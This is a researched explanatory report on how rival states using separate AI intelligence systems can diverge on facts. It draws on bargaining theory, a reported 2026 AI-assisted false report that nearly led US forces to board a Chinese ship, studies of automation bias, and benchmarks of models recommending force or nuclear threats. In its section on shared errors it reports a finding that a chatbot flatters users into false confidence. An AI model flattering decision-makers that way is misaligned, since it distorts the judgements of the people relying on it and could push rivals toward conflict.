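# Keeping rival states on a common factual picture when each relies on its own AI systems

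## Why do rival states need to agree on facts?

Governments learn what their rivals are doing from satellites, intercepted communications, radars and public sources, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to process this material. A *national AI pipeline* is the chain from these sources, through AI models and human analysts, to the assessment a government's leaders read. Rival states build or choose their pipelines separately. Yet to bargain, signal to each other in a crisis and check compliance with agreements, they need to agree on enough of what has happened and what exists. This agreement is a *common factual picture*, and states can have one while still disagreeing about intentions or blame.

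Rival states can lose a common factual picture even without AI, as India and Pakistan did in the winter of 1986–87. The Indian army was holding Brasstacks, its largest exercise up to then, in the Rajasthan desert a few hundred miles from the Pakistani border. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Pakistan took the exercise for a provocation and perhaps the prelude to an attack. Pakistan mobilised, and by January 1987 the two armies faced each other along sensitive stretches of the frontier.

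India then made its own mistake about the position of a Pakistani armoured division. Grant Smith, who ran the State Department's India office at the time, described it in an interview published by the American Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2017). The division had left its garrison, or had failed to return on time. The Indians did not know where it was, assumed it was at a threatening point near their border, and reacted accordingly. It was actually farther back, covering routes by which an Indian force might enter. The United States knew this from its satellites. It would not share the images or the true position, but it told India that the division was not where the Indians thought it was. Smith later heard at a conference that this information had helped to calm things.

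The CIA's South Asia analysts had meanwhile reached a third view, that the manoeuvres were "not a prelude to war". Their paper was attached to a memo from Richard J. Kerr (1986), the agency's deputy director for intelligence. They expected about 150,000 troops and 1,500 tanks, but saw too few air-defence and artillery units for real combat and no forward stocks of fuel or ammunition. They also noted that India had not yet officially notified Pakistan, and suspected that some of the alarm in Islamabad was a bid for more American military aid. People still argue about what India intended. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes a later writer who calls Brasstacks a plan to build up to a fourth war.

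### What rivals can disagree about

Several disagreements overlapped in those months. One was over the raw data, meaning the photographs, intercepts and radar tracks. Washington had satellite intelligence on the missing division, and India apparently had none as good. Another was over what the data show, for instance whether the vehicles in a photograph are tanks, whether they belong to a certain division, or whether that division has fuel dumps behind it. A third was over intentions, namely whether India was training or preparing to invade. The fourth was over blame, and whether the trouble started with the army that massed its troops for an exercise or with the one that mobilised against it.

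*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. It requires states to agree on the data and what they show, but very little on intentions. For example, a state with more launchers than a treaty allows has exceeded the limit whatever its reasons. Much of the evidence comes from *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other remote sensors that a state owns and uses to check a rival's compliance. Because each government keeps its own sensors and archives, two governments can judge compliance with the same treaty from different data. The treaty also does not guarantee that they would interpret identical data the same way.

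Bargaining needs the same two kinds of agreement, at least on matters that bear on military strength. Each side also wants to know what the other would fight for, but they do not have to agree on this. They deal with it through *crisis signalling*, the words and actions by which a state tries to show a rival what it will or will not do. Such signals still depend on agreement about the facts. For example, pulling a division back from the border does not reassure a rival whose analysts believe the division is still there.

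Governments have also developed *confidence-building measures*, steps such as notifications, hotlines and observed exercises that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The notice that Pakistan had not yet received in November 1986 would have been one. William Clark, the American ambassador in Delhi during a later crisis in 1990, told the ADST interviewer that the commander of the Indian army had opened his maps to the embassy and let its defence attaché check them on the ground. An *AI incident channel* would extend the same idea by giving governments a direct line for telling each other about serious events involving AI systems.

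### How a disagreement about strength can hide a deal

In an essay for IGCC, a University of California research institute, Lake and Wan (2025) describe the modern theory of war as a theory of failed bargaining. Fighting is expensive, so the puzzle is why governments do not agree beforehand on roughly what a war would decide. In the best-known treatment, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31.

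This range of deals exists because both sides lose something by fighting. Fearon shows that it always exists under three fairly mild conditions: there is one true probability that a given side would win, neither side's leaders like gambling for its own sake, and the two sides can divide what they are disputing.

Now let the two sides hold different beliefs. Call the whole prize 1. State A puts its chance of winning at *p*, state B puts A's chance at *q*, and fighting would cost them *a* and *b*. A expects *p* − *a* from a war and will refuse any smaller share. B expects 1 − *q* − *b*, so the most it will let A have is *q* + *b*. A deal exists only if A's minimum does not exceed B's maximum, which rearranges to

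*p* − *q* ≤ *a* + *b*.

In other words, the gap between the two estimates must not be larger than the combined cost of the war. This inequality follows from Fearon's terms, though he does not write the condition this way. He says that estimates adding up to more than one will shrink the range and could eliminate it.

Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 1 to each of them, and war would cost each side 0.08. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A demands at least 0.62 and B concedes at most 0.58. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.2 and the combined cost of war is only 0.16. If A's estimate falls to 0.6, its minimum drops to 0.52, and any share for A between 0.52 and 0.58 is better than war for both sides. Correcting one estimate by ten points can therefore make a settlement possible even when neither side's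 interests change.

A deal can become impossible even if only one side expects to win. If A put its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B put A's chance at 0.2, the deal would still vanish. How far apart the estimates can be depends on the costs of war relative to the stakes. In the $100 example they could differ by 40 points before the last deal disappeared, but when a strike costs little and the prize is valuable, even a small gap can rule out a deal. A misplaced armoured division matters in this model because it changes only one side's estimate of how a war would go.

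Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means a probability of about 0.95, the two estimates of Russia's chances differed by 0.45, and a deal would have been possible only if the combined cost of war to both sides was at least 45% of the value of what they were disputing. The Russians refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would have to settle for less.

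Fearon argues that governments in this position have trouble sharing what they know because each has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. If B can announce without risk what it would fight for, it will make whichever announcement gets the smallest demand from A, whether or not it is true. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The CIA's doubts about Pakistani alarm in 1986 followed the same pattern.

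A state can make its threats believable by taking steps, such as mobilising troops, that a government that did not mean to fight would hesitate to take. But mobilising also makes war more likely. States also sometimes prefer not to correct a rival's mistake, because a rival that learns of their military advantage can prepare against it.

Fearon gives equal weight to another cause of war, the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good bargain but at least one of them would have reason to break it later. Better facts would not solve that problem. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. A large gap between *p* and *q* makes a peaceful settlement harder to find, but it is not enough to predict a war.

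### Agreeing to disagree

Fearon considers three sources of such a gap. Leaders may be carried away by emotion and come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric. Military analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions about a new technology or tactic because the world is so complicated. And governments keep secrets, so each knows things the other does not. Fearon argues that only the secrets can explain a disagreement between strictly rational states, relying on the economist John Harsanyi's view that fully rational people with identical information should have identical beliefs.

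Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, drew a consequence from that view. A *prior* is the probability a person gives to something before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

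The proof starts with the set of all states of the world that remain possible given what the two people commonly know. The first person's private information divides this set into pieces, and that person's posterior must be the same in every piece, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event across the whole set is the average of the posteriors in the pieces, so it equals that shared value. The same reasoning applies to the second person, who has the same prior and is averaging over the same set, so the two posteriors are equal.

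Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where both people begin by treating every bias as equally likely. Each sees one toss. The person who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the person who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has seen several tosses and neither knows how many the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough. Three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3, so neither can tell from the figure alone how much evidence the other has. But if they keep exchanging revised figures, they end up with the same one.

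Two of this result's requirements are hard for rival states to meet. One is that their estimates be common knowledge, which means that each side knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Aumann constructs a case in which two people know that their estimates are 1/2 and 1/3 but continue to differ, because one of them is unsure whether the other knows both figures. He says the figures become common knowledge if the two tell each other and trust each other. Governments can exchange estimates, but they can seldom count on trust when they have incentives to bluff.

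The other requirement is the shared prior, and Aumann was uneasy about it. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and accepted that systematic errors of judgement might explain this. He also said that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the difference between them is "innate".

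A small change to his example shows why. Suppose one observer treats every bias as equally likely, while the other starts with a strong belief that the coin is close to fair, as if they had already seen nine heads and nine tails. Both then see the same four tosses, three of them heads. The first observer now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.67, and the second puts it at 0.54. They disagree even though they have no more information to share. After 400 shared tosses with 300 heads, their estimates would be 0.75 and 0.74. Plentiful data about the same coin can shrink this kind of difference, but rival governments rarely have 400 comparable crises to learn from.

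### Can optimism on both sides cause a war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this the mutual-optimism explanation. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) used reasoning close to Aumann's to argue that this explanation fails for rational states.

In a simple dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. The higher number wins, but both must agree to play, and each pays a small fee if they do. Alice might think that a 4, 5 or 6 is good enough to play. But if Bob thinks the same way, he will only agree with at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can at best tie. She therefore decides not to play with a 4, and so does he. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. That leaves only sixes, which would always tie, so neither player has a reason to pay the fee and the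 contest never happens, whatever they roll.

A rival's readiness to fight is evidence of its strength. Fey and Ramsay prove that if two states start with the same prior beliefs, process information rationally and both know when war is about to happen, no equilibrium exists in which they fight because both are optimistic about war. The result still holds under some kinds of imperfect reasoning, such as when leaders ignore bad news. But it assumes that war occurs only if both states choose to stand firm, so either can always have a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay compare this to a hotline. If both states could see war coming, at least one would want to call with an offer that the other would accept.

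Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to that rule. In their model, a satisfied state makes one offer to a challenger whose strength it does not know. Suppose a strong challenger would win a war with probability 0.75 and a weak one with probability 0.25, and each side would lose 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting. Offering 0.65 of the stake would guarantee peace, while only a weak challenger would accept 0.15. By their formula, the satisfied state does better with the low offer unless it puts the probability that the challenger is strong above about 0.71. War breaks out if and only if the satisfied state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the challenger is strong.

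They also built a version with the hotline, in which the satisfied state can reopen talks after every refusal. In that version there is never a war or a concession, because the challenger cannot fight without its opponent's consent and the opponent has no reason to give anything up. Slantchev and Tarar call the result "substantively silly". Fey and Ramsay replied in a later draft, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can occur without war.

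Slantchev and Tarar seem to have the stronger argument about whether the hotline rule is realistic. If India had decided to attack in January 1987, Pakistan could not have prevented it by offering to talk. Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as "mutual optimism", since Fey and Ramsay never denied that hidden information can contribute to war.

The dice game is still useful because it shows the condition under which one side's confidence lowers the other's. Alice revises her opinion because she assumes that Bob reads dice as she does. Slantchev and Tarar mention the opposite case, in which a leader who thinks the opponent cannot see the true balance of forces learns nothing from the opponent's willingness to fight. A government that thinks its rival's AI system is badly built or politically slanted would be in much the same position.

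### Different evidence and different models

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models two rival nations with different prior beliefs about which of them would eventually win if a war were fought to its conclusion. In one of its examples, two countries watch a new weapon being used in someone else's war and draw different lessons from it. Smith and Stam had in mind "underlying differences in how actors think the world works", a phrase quoted in *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay, 2005).

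Fey and Ramsay objected that saying nations fight because they have different priors is about as informative as saying they fight because they like to. Differences in schooling, history and advisers are differences in information acquired earlier, which a theory with a shared prior can accommodate. They also showed that learning the same fact can push two countries' estimates further apart. In their example, two countries with a common prior but different private knowledge estimate country A's chance of victory at 1/2 and 1/3. Both then learn the same new fact, which rules out one possible state of the world. Country A now believes it will certainly win, while country B puts A's chance at 1/2.

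In the bargaining model, the gap has grown from about 0.17 to 0.5. With Fearon's costs of 0.2 a side, a deal was possible before the two countries learned the fact but isn't afterwards, at least until they draw inferences from each other's behaviour. Fey and Ramsay add that beliefs converge once both sides have learned enough. Before then, a partial disclosure can widen the gap.

Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defended their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements. The choice of model may matter little mathematically. Fey and Ramsay themselves prove in their 2007 paper that a model with different priors can always be rewritten as one with a shared prior and imperfect reasoning, and they call the choice "largely one of taste". But for governments that want to narrow a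 disagreement, it matters a great deal whether it comes from different priors or from imperfect reasoning.

In a *difference in evidence*, the two sides disagree because they have seen different data. India's mistake about the Pakistani division was of this kind, and one sentence from Washington partly corrected it. The general remedy is a *shared data arrangement*, under which rivals receive the same measurements or declarations and analyse them separately. In a *difference in model*, the two sides interpret the same data using different rules, assumptions or trained systems. More photographs may not help here, as with the two observers of the coin. In their dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to convert a seismic reading into an explosive yield.

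When rivals disagree because their models differ, they need *calibration*, which means adjusting an instrument or model until its readings match known outcomes, or *joint evaluation*, which means testing AI systems or analytical methods on agreed cases by agreed rules. Both require cases where both sides can learn the true answer. Rivals can arrange this fairly easily for the location of an army division, but it is nearly impossible for the probability of winning a war. Calibration can therefore help most with the factual inputs to a military estimate and much less with the estimate itself.

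AI slightly blurs the distinction between having different evidence and having different models. A trained model's habits of interpretation come partly from its training data, so Fey and Ramsay could fairly say that two such models differ only in the evidence they absorbed earlier. But a government is unlikely to share a classified training set, and two laboratories can train different models on the same data. If two national AI systems interpret the same image differently, the difference is, for practical purposes, in their models.

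Neither remedy works on a government that knows the truth and lies about it, and neither removes a real conflict of interest. Two states can agree on each side's exact chance of winning a war over a valley and still both want the valley. Fearon shows that they may even fight over it if one misjudges how much the other is prepared to suffer to keep it.

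## How can two national AI systems reach different conclusions?

Suppose a Chinese cargo ship in the Arabian Sea leaves its declared route and turns towards Iran, and both American and Chinese intelligence notice. Each country processes its data on the turn in several stages before its leaders read about it. Some stages can produce a difference in evidence and others a difference in model, and by the end it can be hard to tell which has occurred.

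### The systems in use

The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand during the Iraq war. Maven now receives more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Adding large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, used one of these models, Anthropic's Claude,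 through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran.

Chatbots have also spread through ordinary intelligence work. In May 2024 Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though it still needed accreditation (Fortune, 2024). In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised to put leading models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military staff. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes the memo and adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. The Pentagon has also changed suppliers, cancelling Anthropic's contract and turning to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI on the battlefield*. Two American offices could therefore disagree with each other about the cargo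 ship, even before either compares its conclusions with China's.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes less about its systems. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) inferred the PLA's use of generative AI from patents, procurement records, academic papers and contractors' claims. Haver judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work. In a patent application from December 2024, a state-owned institute proposed training a military model on five kinds of intelligence, including human intelligence and satellite imagery. A contractor says it has supplied the PLA with an open-source intelligence tool based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Haver cautions that sellers have reason to exaggerate and that it is unclear how far the PLA will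 rely on such tools.

Purchasing records are further evidence of this. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 covering command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants, which may be well ahead of what it has. RAND (2026) describes integrating AI into military operations as a top priority for Xi Jinping.

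Private Chinese firms also follow American forces. One of them, Jing'an, wrote on social media that it had located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in a few days around the start of February 2026, shortly before the Iran war. It said it had recorded over 100,000 military-related movements. American officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications. Analysts in the Daily Herald's version of the report thought the firms' abilities might be overstated. Ship and flight data of the kind Jing'an describes are largely public, so it could have tracked many vessels without breaking into any communications.

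Much less is known about Russia. Kahn and colleagues list it with the United States and China among the powers experimenting with AI decision aids in their command structures, but this is little evidence of how a Russian system would interpret the ship.

### From the sensor to the briefing

Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course by transponder, and anyone with a receiver can record these signals. Beyond that, the two governments collect different information. The United States may have a satellite photograph of the deck and an intercepted radio call, while China can ask the shipping company what is on board. The ship might even be gathering intelligence for China. *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence* (Trevithick, 2026) relays a report that China uses its merchant fleet for spying. Disagreements that begin at this stage come from differences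 in evidence, unless one side has accepted a forged image.

Next, an image model has to recognise the ship. Developers train it on thousands of pictures with labels such as "tanker" or "container ship", adjusting it until its answers match the labels. American labellers might label every Chinese vessel with a vehicle ramp "possible military transport". Chinese labellers, who have better information about which of these ships work for the navy, might separate those ships from the rest. The two models could then give different answers for the same photograph because they were trained on different labels.

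A model can also fail on views missing from its training images. Fudzilla reported that one American military targeting algorithm was right only about 25% of the time. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, traces such failures to training sets with too many images of one type or from one vantage point. American and Chinese satellites and aircraft do not photograph the same places equally often, so their models probably fail on different images.

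The model's answer is usually a score, and the system alerts an analyst only if the score passes a threshold. Let *s* be the probability that the ship is delivering weapons. If missing a real delivery costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, an alert is worth sending when *sM* is greater than (1 − *s*)*F*, or

*s* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

An American command that considers a missed delivery nine times as bad as a false alarm should set its alert threshold at 0.1. A Chinese command that considers them equally bad should set it at 0.5. If both models give a ship a score of 0.3, the American analyst gets an alert and the Chinese analyst doesn't. This is a difference in model, since the two systems have the same data and produce the same score, but to the analysts it would look like a difference in evidence, because only the American has been told about the ship.

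Each system then combines the alert with other material, a step called fusion. Suppose both systems start from a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a ship making such a turn is carrying weapons. Both receive an intercepted conversation and a news story, each four times as likely to appear if the ship has weapons as if it does not. A system that treats them as independent clues multiplies the odds by 16 and arrives at 64%. But the news story may only be a leak of the same intercept, and a system that therefore counts the two as one clue multiplies the odds by 4 and arrives at 31%. The two governments would then have estimates 33 percentage points apart, based on the same documents.

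Fusion also depends on current, connected databases. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Military Times cites sources who told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that investigators found an analyst's note that others had missed and computer systems that did not exchange data. American forces used AI widely to select targets in that war, but nobody has established what part it played in this strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.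 Iranian officials would have known that the building was a school, so the two governments had different evidence regardless of what software the Americans were using.

A language model may then turn the fused material into a paragraph, where a small change of wording can matter. For example, "industrial equipment with possible nuclear uses" might become "nuclear components". Haver describes a June 2024 study, partly by Chinese military (PLA) researchers, which warned that current models often hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, and called them unsuitable for direct use on open sources. An article in the PLA's newspaper that August pointed out that a model on its own can only draw on its training data and needs fresh intelligence to judge a battlefield. Haver adds that a model built to conform with Communist Party ideology could make Chinese assessments less objective.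 If the American summary describes the ship's turn as sanctions-breaking and the Chinese one as lawful trade, the models have probably added a further difference.

Human analysts should catch some of these problems when they check the summary against its sources. But they can also add new ones, because they trust the software to different degrees and have different assumptions about why Chinese ships go to Iran. Finally, someone shortens the assessment for a briefing. A president might get two sentences that leave out the score of 0.3 and the warning that two clues were really one. The leaders would then have different evidence even if their analysts had the same evidence.

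### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

In the spring of 2026, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report prepared using AI. The report claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. It had circulated across the military during the war with Iran, according to CNN, which broke the story on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

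CNN's story, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length, rests on four anonymous sources who all described plans to intercept the vessel. Only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a special operations command analyst had produced it with the help of AI. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

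Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst used AI twice. The analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like ordinary finished intelligence.

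CNN reports that unnamed "officials" discovered the error. The Jerusalem Post says the analyst found it, but seems to have misread CNN. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that its destination is also unknown. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, so the story had no official confirmation when it appeared.

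"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. A boarding would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic quarrel, but war would have required several further decisions in both capitals. American intelligence has also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 Washington insisted that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. In 2026, AI seems to have made it easier for a single analyst to produce a convincing report. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the military has no common rules for catching them.

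The 2026 incident shows an error on one side. No Chinese AI system is reported to have assessed the same ship, so the incident is not a case of two national systems reaching different conclusions.

Still, the two governments could easily have misunderstood the cause of a dispute over the ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, China could have asked the shipping company about the cargo and denied the charge, and Washington could have replied that it had secret intelligence. Both would then have thought they disagreed because they had different evidence, when in fact a chatbot had misread material the Americans already had. Someone had to compare the report with the underlying documents, some of which were classified, to discover this.

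### Why people accept a machine's answer

The analyst's mistake resembles what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they may act on a false alarm. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

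Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how automation bias and algorithm aversion vary with people's knowledge of AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including urban residents of China and Russia. Participants first tried to identify a military target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as highly competent and others as less so. A participant who gives up a correct answer because of an algorithm's bad advice is showing automation bias, and one who rejects its good advice may be showing algorithm aversion.

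Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected the results.

Kahn and colleagues' earlier experiment tested members of the public, so in May 2025 they repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement, and trusted the algorithm more appropriately, than 702 people from the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. This is mildly encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers (45% of those invited), and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

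The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship also differed from the participants in these experiments, who knew whether an algorithm or a human was advising them. The officers had a report in the usual format, and officials discovered the AI's role only when they looked into it, so a healthy suspicion of AI would not have helped the officers much.

More accurate models may also make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, an American business school, in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong.

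Differences in human review could lead two governments to different conclusions even if their models were equally good. Suppose each side's model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its assessments, and American reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes while Chinese reviewers catch four-fifths. Then 8% of American assessments would reach leaders with a serious mistake, compared with 2% of Chinese ones. There is no good public evidence on which country's reviewers are more careful.

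### Could both sides make the same mistakes?

Rival systems may also reach the same conclusion, because language models everywhere learn from much the same internet text. If that text repeats a false story about a shipping company, an American model and a Chinese one may both learn it.

The two countries' developers also build on each other's work. The PLA researchers behind the June 2024 study made their tool from Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Haver judges it very likely that the Chinese military and defence industry have used OpenAI's models as well. Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can use it to copy the logic of the public models behind Pentagon systems without breaking into any system. Some American companies, including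 Airbnb, have in turn built products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. These commercial products do not show that American intelligence agencies use Chinese models.

The confrontation with Iran is a more direct example because Claude was used on both sides, either at the same time or within months. Central Command used it through Maven. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had built a tool with Claude to track American naval forces from public data, including transponder identifiers and queries for commercial satellite images.

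Shared errors would make open disagreement rarer, but they would also make it less reliable as a warning that a system is wrong. Suppose two systems answer the same yes-or-no questions and each is wrong with probability *q*. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, they disagree with probability 2(1 − *r*)*q*(1 − *q*), and both are wrong with probability *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 10% and uncorrelated errors, they disagree on 18% of questions and are both wrong on 1%. If the correlation rises to 0.5, they disagree on 9% and are both wrong on 5.5%. Two governments that took agreement as confirmation would then accept a wrong answer more than five times as often.

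No public measurement of *r* seems to exist for American and Chinese military systems. Researchers can compare commercial models from the two countries, but they cannot test the versions that each military has trained on its own secret material. That training, along with separate sensors and thresholds, should make the systems less alike. They probably still share some errors, but a common base model probably wouldn't make them agree about the cargo ship when only China could ask the company what was on board.

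A flaw that both systems share can even lead them to opposite conclusions. Defense One describes a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot's tendency to flatter users gave them false confidence and reinforced their existing views. If two rivals each have an even chance of winning a war and both ask the same flattering model about their prospects, it might raise each government's estimate of its own chances by ten points. State A would then put its chance of winning at 0.6, while state B would put A's chance at 0.4. This gap of 0.2 exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war in the earlier bargaining example, which were 0.16, so it would be enough to rule out a deal.

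## How differently do AI models from different countries judge a crisis?

Since late 2024, several teams have given the same crisis scenarios to commercial AI models from the United States and China. The models often disagree sharply, but their country of origin explains little of the disagreement.

### Which models recommend force?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, began this work with the American company Scale AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 66,473 multiple-choice questions to seven models. Specialists in international relations wrote the 400 scenarios behind the questions, with equal numbers on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario had blanks for an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", which the team filled with real countries. In one scenario,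 A has declared a border treaty void and B insists that the border is settled. The model must choose whether A should accept this or rush troops into the disputed area, answering only with a letter.

When the only options were to use force or not, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta each chose force more than 40% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about 15% of the time. Qwen2 was the only Chinese model in the group, so the figures cannot show whether Chinese models in general are more aggressive. Two models from the same company can also differ a lot. With the added option of only threatening force, the smaller Llama still chose actual force at a 26% higher rate than the larger one. Models that chose force more often were not always less willing to make agreements. Claude and Qwen2 differed widely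 on force, yet they were the two most cooperative models, each taking the cooperative option about nine times in ten.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Qwen2, a Chinese model, and two American models, Gemini and the smaller Llama, all recommended force more than half the time to the United States and Britain, while no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios they had used for all five countries, so it doesn't simply come from giving different countries different crises.

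In May 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* previewed a nuclear version of the test on seven American and Chinese models. In the preview, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, were also the most likely to threaten nuclear use and to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. The paper called for common benchmarks between the two countries.

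The published results are much less alarming than the preview. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, four from each country, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers about escalation. DeepSeek did so in 0.75%. Almost every answer from every model advised against building nuclear weapons. These figures should replace those in the preview, including wherever it is cited as evidence of a specifically Chinese danger.

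The team wrote 151 scenarios. They asked each version of every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In one scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model can recommend restraint, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. Other questions ask whether a country should cooperate on arms control.

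| Model | Developer's country | Chose nuclear threat or use | Rejected arms-control cooperation | Gave one answer in all five runs (escalation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 9.9% | 53.6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 13.2% | 69.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 15.1% | 43.9% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 9.7% | 47.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 20.3% | 52.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 8.3% | 40.6% | 49% |
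| GLM-4.7 | China | 22.9% | 72.0% | 31% |
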